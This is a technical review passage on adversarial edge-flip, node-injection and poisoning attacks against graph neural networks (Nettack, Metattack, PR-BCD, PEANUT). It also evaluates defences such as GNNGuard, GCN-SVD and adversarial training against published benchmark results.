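*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) introduced an attack that needs only one query and no training. The attack adds new nodes to a graph and connects them to the existing ones with weighted edges.

They derived the weights from a simplified two-layer GCN without a ReLU. Suppose that the new nodes have features of zero, and let B be the matrix of weights between existing nodes (rows) and new nodes (columns). The vectors of the existing nodes then change by

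B Bᵀ X Θ,

where Θ is the weight matrix. Information travels from the existing nodes to the new ones in the first layer and back in the second. If the attacker limits the sum of the squared weights in B, the change is largest when every column of B is a multiple of the dominant eigenvector of HHᵀ, where H = XΘ. This eigenvector gives the most weight to nodes whose vectors are long and point in similar directions. An attacker who doesn't know Θ uses the node vectors that the network produces just before the readout.

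The derivation assumes the attacker can set the normalised weights directly. In a network that calculates S itself, adding edges also changes the weights of existing edges. The attacker also needs the node vectors from before the readout, which a service that returns only a label or a probability wouldn't reveal.

For graph classification, Kohli and Sikdar tested the attack on a two-layer GIN, not a GCN. Accuracy fell on six datasets, including MUTAG, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, as they added up to ten nodes. Ten nodes is a large addition to a molecule in MUTAG, where the median graph has 17 nodes. Adding more nodes didn't always lower accuracy further, because the attack moves the vectors as far as possible in any direction, including towards the correct class.

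Kohli and Sikdar compared the attack with random weights on five datasets where the task is to predict a number, such as how well a substance dissolves, and random weights increased the error more on two of them. They didn't make this comparison on graph classification, so it is unclear how much the eigenvector contributes when the task is to classify whole graphs. Where edge weights should be 0 or 1, a simple safeguard is to reject any graph with fractional weights. Kohli and Sikdar also recommend filtering the input.

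### Changing the training data

*Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (Dineen, Haque and Bielskas, 2021) attacks the training data instead of the graph being classified. Its classifier is close to the standard design, with two graph convolutions, a mean readout and a linear output layer. It sorts synthetic graphs into eight types, such as circles and cubes, using node degrees as features.

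In each trial, the attacker chose ten training graphs and inserted a dense random subgraph of ten nodes into each. The classifier then trained for one more pass over the data. An attacker that learned which graphs to choose did modestly better than one that chose them at random. With only 30 test graphs, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by more than three percentage points, so this is weak evidence about how well poisoning works. The attack did less damage on larger graphs of 1,500 to 2,000 nodes when the inserted subgraph stayed the same size. A mean readout dilutes small changes in large graphs, which could explain this.

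### When a flip changes the correct answer

Adding an edge between carbon C1 and oxygen O3 in ethanol turns the chain into a ring, which is the graph of ethylene oxide when hydrogens are left out. Ethylene oxide is a well-known mutagen, while ethanol tests negative in the standard bacterial test for mutations. A classifier that changed its label from "not mutagenic" to "mutagenic" after the edge was added would be right, but an experiment that assumed the true label stayed the same would count the change as a successful attack.

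Other flips produce graphs that can't be molecules, for example by giving a carbon atom too many bonds. Ma and colleagues avoided chemical datasets for this reason and used only social networks, where they considered small changes unlikely to create abnormal structures. They suggested that an attacker with knowledge of the field could exclude invalid graphs.

They also argued that rewiring is hard to notice because it changes the eigenvalues of the Laplacian less than adding or deleting edges does. On REDDIT-12K, the average number of connected components rose from 2.6 to 3.0 after successful rewiring attacks, but to 5.2 after the same number of additions or deletions. However, a change that is hard to notice can still alter the correct label. The two flips that turn ethanol into dimethyl ether are a single rewiring, and because both molecules are chains of three nodes, the eigenvalues don't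 change.

A flip can change the correct label if it changes the object itself, as when a chemist replaces one molecule with another, but not if it changes only the record of the object. For example, an enzyme is still an enzyme if someone measures a distance wrongly, and bots don't affect whether a rumour is true.

After 46 edge flips in a protein graph with 73 edges, the altered structure may point to the wrong label, and even the best possible classifier might then predict that label. To separate a classifier's own errors from unavoidable ones, researchers need to know what the best possible classifier would predict.

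### Over-robustness

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for node classification. They generated random graphs from a model whose probabilities were all known. Each node belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. Each node's features come from a normal distribution centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other.

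They then added a new node to a fully labelled graph and let an attacker add or remove a limited number of its edges. Because they knew the probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of the new node before and after the attack. They used this as the reference and considered only cases where the GNN agreed with it at the start. There are two ways for the GNN to go wrong:

- The most likely class stays the same but the GNN changes its prediction. This is an adversarial example in the usual sense.
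- The most likely class changes but the GNN keeps its prediction. They called this over-robustness.

For example, suppose that p is greater than q and that edges are rare, so missing edges carry little information. Ignoring features, a node's most likely class is then the class of most of its neighbours. If a node has three neighbours, all from its own class, it takes four edge flips to make the other class more likely. The attacker could add four neighbours from the other class, or remove two existing neighbours and add two from the other class. If the GNN keeps its prediction until the seventh flip, an ordinary test would record it as robust to six flips, but its prediction no longer matches the most likely class after the fourth, fifth and sixth.

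Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes, the most likely class changes in a large fraction of the altered graphs that commonly used budgets allow. Nodes in real networks often have few neighbours, so even a small budget can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. Every GNN they tested was over-robust, meaning that it sometimes kept its prediction after the most likely class had changed. Over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness that an ordinary test would measure. The same GNNs also had real adversarial examples. Both can be true because a GNN can react too strongly to some edge flips and too weakly to others.

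Measuring robustness alone is also flawed because it doesn't penalize over-robustness. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, so it is perfectly robust by the usual measure. A graph classifier that ignores edges is likewise unaffected by edge flips, but it will miss every case in which a flip changes the correct label.

A classifier can be highly robust without losing accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that for a newly added node, a classifier exists that is as accurate as possible and has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. In practice, they reduced over-robustness by combining GNNs with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along edges. The combination didn't reduce accuracy or robustness to real adversarial examples.

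All of these results are about single nodes, so they don't give the rate of over-robustness in whole-graph classifiers. Label propagation wouldn't carry over directly either, because labels can't spread between graphs that share no edges. One could measure the rate directly on the component-counting task, where the correct answer is known after every flip. But Dai and colleagues rejected flips that joined or split components, so their experiment counts the times the classifier wrongly changed its answer but not the times it wrongly kept it.

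## What do attacks on node classifiers add to the evidence?

Most of the direct evidence about the two-layer network that Kipf and Welling published comes from attacks on node classifiers, because attacks on graph classifiers mostly targeted other designs. An attacker can make a GCN mislabel almost any paper in a citation network by changing a few edges and features around that paper.

Node classification became the usual testing ground partly because Kipf and Welling built the GCN for it, and partly because one citation network provides thousands of test cases. Attackers are also easy to imagine. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) mentioned spammers who add false information to social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. Later researchers could reuse the same material, as Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023)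 did in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, taking their datasets, attacks and classifiers from one shared software library.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, tries to change the label of one target node. The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the classifier's weights, and trains a surrogate: a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, whose class scores are

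S² X W,

where W has one column per class. Nettack then works greedily:

1. For every allowed edge flip, calculate the target's margin on the surrogate after the flip.
2. Do the same for every allowed change to a node's features.
3. Make the single change that lowers the margin most.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The first step is fast because the target's row of S² is zero for all nodes more than two steps away, and a formula updates the other entries after each edge flip. The result is exact for the surrogate model, whereas Zügner and colleagues found that gradients sometimes had the wrong sign.

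The four-node example shows how the scoring works. Its edges are 1–2 and 3–4, and its features are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Suppose the surrogate has weight 1 and puts a node in class A if its value exceeds 0.5. If node 2 is the target, the single flips give:

| Flip | Value of node 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | A |
| Remove 1–2 or 3–4 | 1 | A |
| Add 1–3 or 1–4 | 0.62 | A |
| Add 2–3 or 2–4 | 0.37 | B |

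Nettack would add the edge 2–3 or 2–4. This is a direct attack, because it changes the target's own edges. In an indirect attack, the attacker can change only other nodes, such as node 1, and no single flip there is enough.

### A test for unnoticeable changes

Nettack also rejects flips that would visibly change the network's degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. Nettack fits this curve to the degrees before the attack, to those after it, and to both lists combined. If l is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

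Λ = 2 (l_before + l_after − l_combined).

Λ is close to zero when one curve fits both lists about as well as two separate curves do. A conventional test would report a difference only when Λ exceeds 3.84, while Nettack rejects any flip that brings Λ to about 0.004 or more. That threshold would reject 95% of pairs of networks drawn from the same power law. A second test allows a new word in a paper only if it often occurs alongside the words already in it.

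The degree test applies to the whole network, so an attacker can still replace most of one node's neighbours. It also doesn't check whether the correct label has changed. For example, Λ would be zero for the two flips that turn ethanol into dimethyl ether.

### Direct and indirect attacks

Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of five random splits of the data: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 others. The budget for each target was its degree plus two changes. They then retrained a standard GCN, with its ReLU, on the altered graph. The table gives the percentage of targets that the GCN labelled correctly. Cora-ML is a citation network of 2,810 papers, and PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs.

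| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient, direct | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Random new edges to other classes, direct | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 67 | 62 | 86 |

Nettack's indirect attack could change only five of the target's neighbours, and it did less damage than adding random edges at the target itself. In the citation networks, Nettack changed word features as well as edges, so those results don't measure structural perturbation alone. But the direct attack also succeeded on PolBlogs, which has no node features.

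Zügner and colleagues also broke down the results of the direct attack by the target's degree:

| Degree of target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack (%) | 88 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct after Nettack (%) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

High-degree nodes seem hardly safer than others, but the attacker was also allowed many more edge flips against them. The budget was the node's degree plus two, which is enough to remove all its edges and add two new ones. With a fixed number of flips, high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

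The attacker doesn't need to know the whole graph. A direct attack with Nettack still did substantial damage when the attacker knew only the 10% of the graph nearest the target, while an indirect attack required knowing about 75% of the graph.

### Deleting a single edge

In their tests on node classification, Dai and colleagues gave the attacker a much smaller budget. It could delete only one edge, within two steps of the target node, and the trained GCN was left unchanged. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent.

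| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 71.6 | 79.9 |
| Random deletion | 78.5 | 67.6 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 62.7 | 72.8 |
| Every deletion tried | 70.7 | 62.5 | 71.8 |

The last row is the exact worst case for this budget. On Cora, 13% of the GCN's correct predictions change under at least one allowed deletion. Chen and colleagues' exhaustive test gave a similar figure, 14%, for deletions on Cora, but 80% for additions. Dai and colleagues' results therefore understate how vulnerable a GCN is when an attacker can either add or delete a single edge.

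In another test, the GCN had to pick out abnormal transactions in a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. The worst single deletion lowered its accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

### Metattack

Nettack attacks one node at a time. Metattack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), instead alters the graph before training to lower accuracy across all its nodes.

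The difficulty is that a flip changes the trained weights as well as the input. If θ_t stands for the weights after t steps of training, each step is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t, A),

where L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. Every step depends on A. Zügner and Günnemann trained a linearised GCN for 100 steps and then applied the chain rule backwards through all of them. This gives a number g_uv for each pair of nodes, which measures how fast the loss after training would rise if A_uv increased. The score of a flip is

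g_uv (1 − 2A_uv),

which reverses the sign for existing edges, because flipping them lowers A_uv from 1 to 0. Metattack makes the flip with the highest score, trains the surrogate again and repeats. The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's own predictions in their place.

With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the altered graph mislabelled these percentages of the nodes:

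| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Random | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The random attack used the true labels to remove edges within classes and add edges between classes. On Cora-ML, 5% of the edges is about 400 flips, and the GCN mislabelled about 200 more papers, or about one for every two flips. On Citeseer, the GCN became less accurate than a logistic regression that used only the words in each paper.

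Most of the damage came through the weights learned in training. In a separate test on Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges. A GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Edge changes that ruin training can therefore be almost harmless to an already trained model.

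About 81% of Metattack's flips on Cora-ML added edges, and 71% joined papers from different classes. That pattern doesn't fully explain the damage, since the random attack followed the same pattern and did much less damage. Zügner and Günnemann did not explain what makes the chosen edges so harmful.

### Larger graphs

An attack that stores a number for every pair of nodes soon runs out of memory. For Pubmed's 19,717 nodes, it needs about 20 GB. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler and colleagues solved this problem with an attack called PR-BCD, which works on a random sample of pairs:

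1. Give each pair in the sample a probability of being flipped, and change its edge weight by that amount.
2. Adjust the probabilities along the gradient to raise the loss, while keeping the expected number of flips within the budget.
3. Keep the promising pairs, replace the others with new random pairs, and repeat.
4. At the end, use the probabilities to draw the actual flips.

They also found that cross-entropy is a poor attack objective when many nodes share one perturbation budget. The attacker can raise it by increasing the loss on nodes that are already misclassified, which doesn't lower accuracy. On Pubmed, computing the loss only on nodes that the GCN still labelled correctly made a greedy attack about twice as effective.

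Node classifiers were also fragile on large graphs. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, the level of a neural network that ignores edges. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports similar damage on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,000 papers. A GCN's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 63.1% with 1% of the edges changed, 48.9% with 5% and 41.8% with 10%.

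Geisler and colleagues also used PR-BCD to attack single nodes, with a budget of edge changes equal to a quarter of the target's degree. The attack changed the GCN's prediction for 38% of the targets on Cora-ML and 92% on ogbn-arxiv. The rate may be higher on ogbn-arxiv because a larger graph has many more nodes to connect the target to.

### What later tests changed

Attack papers often tested their methods under favourable conditions. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues re-tested seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments. They objected that Nettack's way of choosing targets, which many later papers copied, could leave out well-connected nodes. They therefore included the ten correctly labelled nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest among their 50 targets, and tuned each GCN on clean data first. The table gives the percentage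 of targets that a GCN mislabelled after one change:

| Attack | Cora, evasion | Cora, poisoning | Citeseer, evasion | Citeseer, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |

The baseline chooses edges based on the nodes' degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. On these two datasets, it was about half as successful as the other attacks, and neither Nettack nor PR-BCD was consistently better than the other.

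These rates are far below the 80% of Cora papers that Chen and colleagues could affect by adding one edge. They tried every flip on the actual classifier, while the benchmark attacks used a surrogate to select changes. Targets and tuning also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from flips that the attacks missed.

Attackers often can't alter existing edges, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a shift towards attacks that add new nodes instead. Günnemann's group has since turned to guarantees against poisoning, most recently in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The older attacks are still standard tests. *Less is More* (2025) used Nettack, Metattack and PR-BCD to test a new model, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) adapted PR-BCD to attack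 a defended GCN.

### The GCN as a surrogate

Nettack and Metattack both choose their flips using a linearised GCN, and those flips often work on other models. In Zügner and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, Nettack's direct attack lowered the share of correctly labelled targets from 84% to 17% for Column Networks, another message-passing design. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks through the graph and doesn't use node features, the share fell from 82% to 2% when they changed only edges.

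Other surrogates can work better against some targets. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, planned edge flips using a surrogate that spreads reputation scores along edges and has no neural network. Nettack was more effective against a GCN, but Wang and Gong's attack was more effective against DeepWalk and two similar methods. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight GNNs as surrogates for one another. Attacks planned on a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, transferred best. Attacks planned on the others, including the GCN, generally transferred poorly, although the GCN itself was an easy target.

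An attack planned on a surrogate model is also somewhat weaker against a GCN than one applied to the GCN directly. With a budget equal to the target node's degree, an attack planned on simple graph convolution changed 82% of a GCN's predictions on Cora-ML, while PR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues applied directly to the GCN, changed 96%.

Because so many attacks are developed using a GCN, researchers know most about the weaknesses that other models share with it. A different network may do well against these attacks because it resists attacks in general, or only because its weaknesses differ from the GCN's.

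### What carries over to whole graphs

Node classifiers and graph classifiers use the same GCN layer, so a flip changes S in the same way and moves the vectors of nearby nodes just as far, whether the network then labels each node or pools the vectors. Attacks on node classifiers are therefore good evidence that a few flips can greatly change individual node vectors, but they don't measure how much of that change remains after the readout.

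Nettack's surrogate, which omits the ReLU, can also fail when the model has a readout. In the four-node example, adding edge 2–3 changes the whole graph's label, but the surrogate's mean is 0 before the attack and after any of the six single flips. An attacker using it could not tell a harmful flip from a harmless one. The example is unusually symmetrical, but it shows that a surrogate that works for classifying a node may not work for classifying the graph that contains it.

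Attacks on node and graph classifiers can have similar success rates, but the attacker's options differ greatly. One change made a GCN mislabel about 30% of the targets in Cora, and in Ma and colleagues' tests, one rewiring changed 9–23% of a GCN's labels for whole social networks. A paper in Cora has more than 2,000 possible new neighbours, while an atom in a typical MUTAG molecule has fewer than 16. Percentage budgets aren't comparable either, because one budget covers thousands of nodes in a citation network, while each molecule or protein has its own. Nettack's degree test is of little use for small graphs, since 17 atoms are too few to fit a power law reliably.

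Many attacks on node classifiers also exploit the tendency of connected nodes to share a label. An attacker can do a lot of damage in a citation network just by linking papers on different subjects. In MUTAG the label belongs to the whole molecule, so the atoms have no class labels to exploit. An attacker can still join atoms of different elements, but such bonds are common in ordinary molecules.

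The largest difference is that training and test papers share one graph, so the choice of training papers affects how easily an attacker can change the predicted labels of the others. Miller and colleagues trained GCNs on well-connected papers, or on papers chosen so that the others had labelled neighbours. Compared with choosing training papers at random, this frequently meant that an attacker who changed only edges needed two to four times as many flips to reach the same success rate.

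In graph classification, editing a test molecule doesn't change the training molecules or the weights. Metattack's results therefore don't apply to an attacker who can only submit altered graphs to a trained classifier. An attacker who can alter the training set can still poison the classifier, and *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers that threat for both node and graph classification.

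## Do defences or other architectures resist better?

Several defences make a GCN harder to fool with standard attacks, but most of the gain disappears when the attacker adapts to the defence. Other graph neural networks fail on different edge flips, and none of the common ones is consistently safer. Nearly all the evidence comes from node classification, so the results below are about that task unless stated otherwise.

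### How the main defences work

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into those that clean the graph, those that change the training and those that change the model's architecture.

The simplest way to clean a graph is to delete edges between dissimilar nodes. In a citation graph, GCN-Jaccard compares the two papers joined by each edge. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either. The defence deletes the edge if this similarity is at or below a threshold. For example, if one paper contains only the words "graph" and "learning" and the other only "protein" and "cell", their similarity is 0 and GCN-Jaccard deletes the edge.

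GCN-SVD cleans the graph with singular value decomposition, which writes A as a sum of simple patterns, each scaled by a number called a singular value. The defence keeps only the patterns with the largest values, because Nettack's flips mostly affect the others. However, this can help the attacker. In the four-node example, adding edge 2–3 turns the graph into the chain 1–2–3–4. Keeping the two largest of the four singular values raises the weight of the harmful edge from 1 to 1.17, lowers the weights of the two original edges to 0.72, and creates a new connection between nodes 1 and 4. As a result, the defence lowers the readout from 0.316 to 0.19.

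Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph during training. It starts with a matrix M equal to A, then adjusts M and the GCN's weights in turn to minimise

classification loss + a ‖M − A‖² + b Σ M_uv ‖x_u − x_v‖² + c (sum of M's singular values) + d (sum of M's entries).

Here x_u is node u's feature vector, scaled according to the node's degree, and a, b, c and d are constants. The first penalty keeps M close to the original graph, and the second discourages edges between nodes with dissimilar features. The last two favour a low-rank matrix with few edges.

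GNNGuard reweights the messages without changing the graph. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two nodes that each edge connects. It ignores edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to edges with a higher similarity. In the four-node example, nodes 2 and 3 have the features 1 and −1, so their similarity is −1. GNNGuard therefore ignores the added edge, and the label stays A.

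Robust averages also work inside the network. The soft median finds the median of the vectors that a node combines, then takes a weighted average in which a vector's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance from that median. After the attack, node 2 combines 1, 1 and −1. A typical weighting formula gives these values weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the result is 0.87, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. The soft medoid, an earlier method from the same research group, bases the weights on each vector's total distance from the others.

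Two more defences rely on randomness. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with high variance. GRAND randomly blanks out nodes' features during training and penalises the network if its predictions change as a result.

### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Most papers that propose a defence test it with flips planned on an undefended GCN, often by Nettack or Metattack. This shows only that the defence stops those flips. An attacker who knows about GCN-Jaccard can link the paper on "graph" and "learning" to one that contains "learning" and "protein". Their similarity is 1/3, so GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of 0 keeps the edge, even if the papers belong to different classes.

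Any attack gives an upper bound on the lowest margin an attacker could reach, but the bound is too high if the attack uses its budget on edges the defence deletes. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, gives a tighter bound. The same problem had already arisen with image classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that other researchers easily circumvented ten methods for detecting altered images, and that a later study broke seven of the nine defences it examined.

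### Seven defences tested again

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven of their 49 defences before running any experiments: GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and a GCN with the soft median. They took two from the category of simple graph cleaning and one, usually the most cited, from each of the other categories they tested. Many of the defences did poorly with their published settings, so the team tuned each one to withstand adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

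The amount of work needed to adapt an attack varied. For GCN-Jaccard, a first working version took about half an hour, because the attack only had to skip edges that the defence would delete. GCN-SVD took three days. The gradients of a singular value decomposition are unstable, so they replaced the filtered version of A + C, where C holds the flips, with

filtered A + C ∘ W.

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_uv estimates how much of a flip between u and v remains after filtering. The estimate is highest for nodes that dominate the largest patterns in the graph. These nodes tend to have many neighbours, and the successful attacks mostly connected such nodes.

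Attacking Pro-GNN required several techniques. The attackers planned flips against multiple copies of the model trained from different random starting weights, left out the slow low-rank penalty while planning, and started from flips that already worked on a GCN. They tested the final flips on the complete, unmodified version of every defence.

They tested on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with both evasion and poisoning. In half the tests the attacker had one budget for the whole graph, and in the other half it targeted single nodes. They compared the adaptive attacks with flips planned on an ordinary GCN. They summarised each defence's robustness over a range of budgets in one number, which for attacks on the whole graph is the area between the defence's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores edges.

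Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average. GCN-SVD did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one of the two tests on the whole network and 9% in the other, with 2.5% of the edges changed for poisoning and 5% for evasion. Random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. The results also depended on the dataset, with GRAND a good choice on Citeseer but weaker on Cora-ML.

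The comparison may even overstate how robust the defences are. Several research groups have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while each adaptive attack was a first attempt, so a better attack is more likely to exist for the defences than for the GCN. But the adaptive attackers knew everything about the model, and a defence that fails against them may still stop an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

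The tests also undermined some of the reasoning behind the defences. Effective attacks on an undefended GCN can also change the largest singular values, so keeping only those values doesn't reliably remove an attack. Attacks on GCN-Jaccard joined papers from different classes about as often as attacks on a plain GCN did, which suggests shared words are a poor guide to which edges are harmful.

### Adversarial training

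Adversarial training attacks the model during training, so that it learns from the altered graphs. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over A′ in 𝒜 of loss(f_θ(A′, X), y).

Each step first searches for harmful flips within the budget 𝒜, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered graph.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests for three reasons. If the training graph is already poisoned, adversarial training teaches the model to fit graphs close to the poisoned one. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to trace its effects through every simulated attack, which takes a great deal of computation. The gains reported in earlier papers came from additional techniques, such as training the model on its own predictions.

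Gosch, Geisler and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that when the test nodes are part of the training graph, a model can appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph. They kept the test nodes out of training and used more flexible networks that learn how to spread information along edges. Under these conditions, adversarial training became one of the strongest defences against edge changes.

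More recent work has applied adversarial training to changes in node features. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, by Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, gives a formula for the worst feature change in a GCN without the ReLU. If ΔX is the change in the features and W is the product of the weight matrices, an L-layer network's output changes by

Sᴸ ΔX W.

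The largest eigenvalue of S is 1, and its eigenvector has entry √(d_v + 1) at node v, where d_v is the node's degree. A feature change that follows this pattern passes through any number of layers without shrinking. The worst change therefore moves every node's features in the direction that W amplifies most, by an amount proportional to √(d_v + 1). In ethanol, the change at the middle carbon is √3/√2 times the change at each of the other two atoms. The principle is named for this split between the amounts, which depend only on the graph, and the direction, which depends only on the weights.

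The paper's defence, SepAT, penalises the network during training if its output changes when the features move along this direction. Against the attack it trains on, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. Accuracy on clean data fell by between 0.5 and 2.2 points. The paper tests no other attacks, so a different one might undo the gain, and its theory doesn't cover edge flips.

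Mafi and colleagues explain that making W smaller does not help, because halving W halves both the effect of an attack and the margin that the attack has to overcome. GCORN, which Abbahaddou and colleagues designed mainly to defend against feature changes, instead keeps each weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that the matrix stretches no direction much more than another.

### The 2026 benchmark

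The largest recent comparison is *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which covers four undefended networks, nine defences and six datasets. Choosing settings for the models took 354,501 training runs, and testing attacks took another 98,960.

The table below gives results for the undefended GCN and seven of the defences. Each figure is the percentage of target nodes that an already trained model mislabelled after one change, averaged over seven attacks. Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

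| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 25.4 | 38.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 | 19.6 | not given |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 31.4 |

ElasticGNN lets neighbours differ sharply across a few edges instead of smoothing every edge equally. RUNG goes further by reducing or removing the influence of neighbours whose features are very different from a node's own.

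GNNGuard was the most robust on the citation networks, where linked papers tend to be similar. Even with five changes per target, attacks succeeded only 17.6% of the time on average across Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. It did much worse on Squirrel, a Wikipedia network. On Chameleon, also a Wikipedia network, no attack succeeded, but only because GNNGuard had deleted every edge. The targets are always nodes the model labels correctly before the attack, so the success rates don't account for other nodes that a defence mislabels on the clean graph.

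GNNGuard's lead is also less certain because Ngo and colleagues didn't design their attacks to get past it. They wanted to study attackers who don't know which defence they face, and ran adaptive attacks only on ElasticGNN and RGCN, where these attacks made little difference. In the earlier adaptive tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues got past GNNGuard by joining nodes with very similar features and by deleting more edges than usual.

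The results for GRAND show how weak a test of this kind can be. The benchmark's simple baseline attack was much weaker than the leading attacks on a GCN, but against GRAND it was the best of all seven attacks in 26 of 30 comparisons. The more sophisticated attacks had evidently optimised for weaknesses that GRAND doesn't share.

A recent defence, *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), builds on the observation that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern. They join unlike nodes where neighbours are usually similar, and similar nodes where neighbours are usually unlike. The network compares neighbours separately in several sets of learned features and filters out those that look wrong in each set. It also confines each class to a sphere in the space of node vectors. An attacker who knows the filter could look for edges that pass it, so a convincing test would use an attack that tries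 to do this. The RUNG paper's own tests included adaptive attacks, but this is still not routine.

### Do other networks share the weakness?

In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, GraphSAGE was the most robust undefended network. It applies separate weights to a node's own vector and to its neighbours' vectors, which may help it keep the node's own information. Nettack made a trained GraphSAGE mislabel 44.8% of the targets, averaged over budgets of one to five changes, compared with 48.5% for GIN and 51.2% for the GCN. When the attack came before training, the rates were 48.0% for GraphSAGE and 53.5% for the GCN, and GIN did no better than the GCN.

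These differences are small, and Nettack selects its flips using a simplified GCN, which probably puts the GCN at a disadvantage. The ranking also changed on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, where the strongest attack made GraphSAGE mislabel 71% of the targets after five changes and the GCN 59%.

The four-node example shows how an attack planned on one network can miss another's weak point. Suppose the network adds the vectors of a node and its neighbours, as GIN does, instead of averaging them with S. The readout before any attack is then 2 instead of 0.5, and the equivalent threshold, still 80% of the readout, is 1.6.

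| Flip | GCN readout | Label at 0.4 | Sum readout | Label at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | A | 2 | A |
| Add 2–3 | 0.316 | B | 1.75 | A |
| Remove 1–2 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | B |

A single edge flip changes each network's label, but the flip that works on the GCN does not work on the network that uses sum aggregation. That network appears robust if the attacker tries only the GCN's flip, but removing one edge changes its label.

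For whole-graph classification, the best comparison comes from GRABNEL, an attack by Wan and colleagues that targets each classifier directly and so doesn't favour one design. The GCN and GIN were equally vulnerable to it on PROTEINS, and neither was consistently safer on the other datasets.

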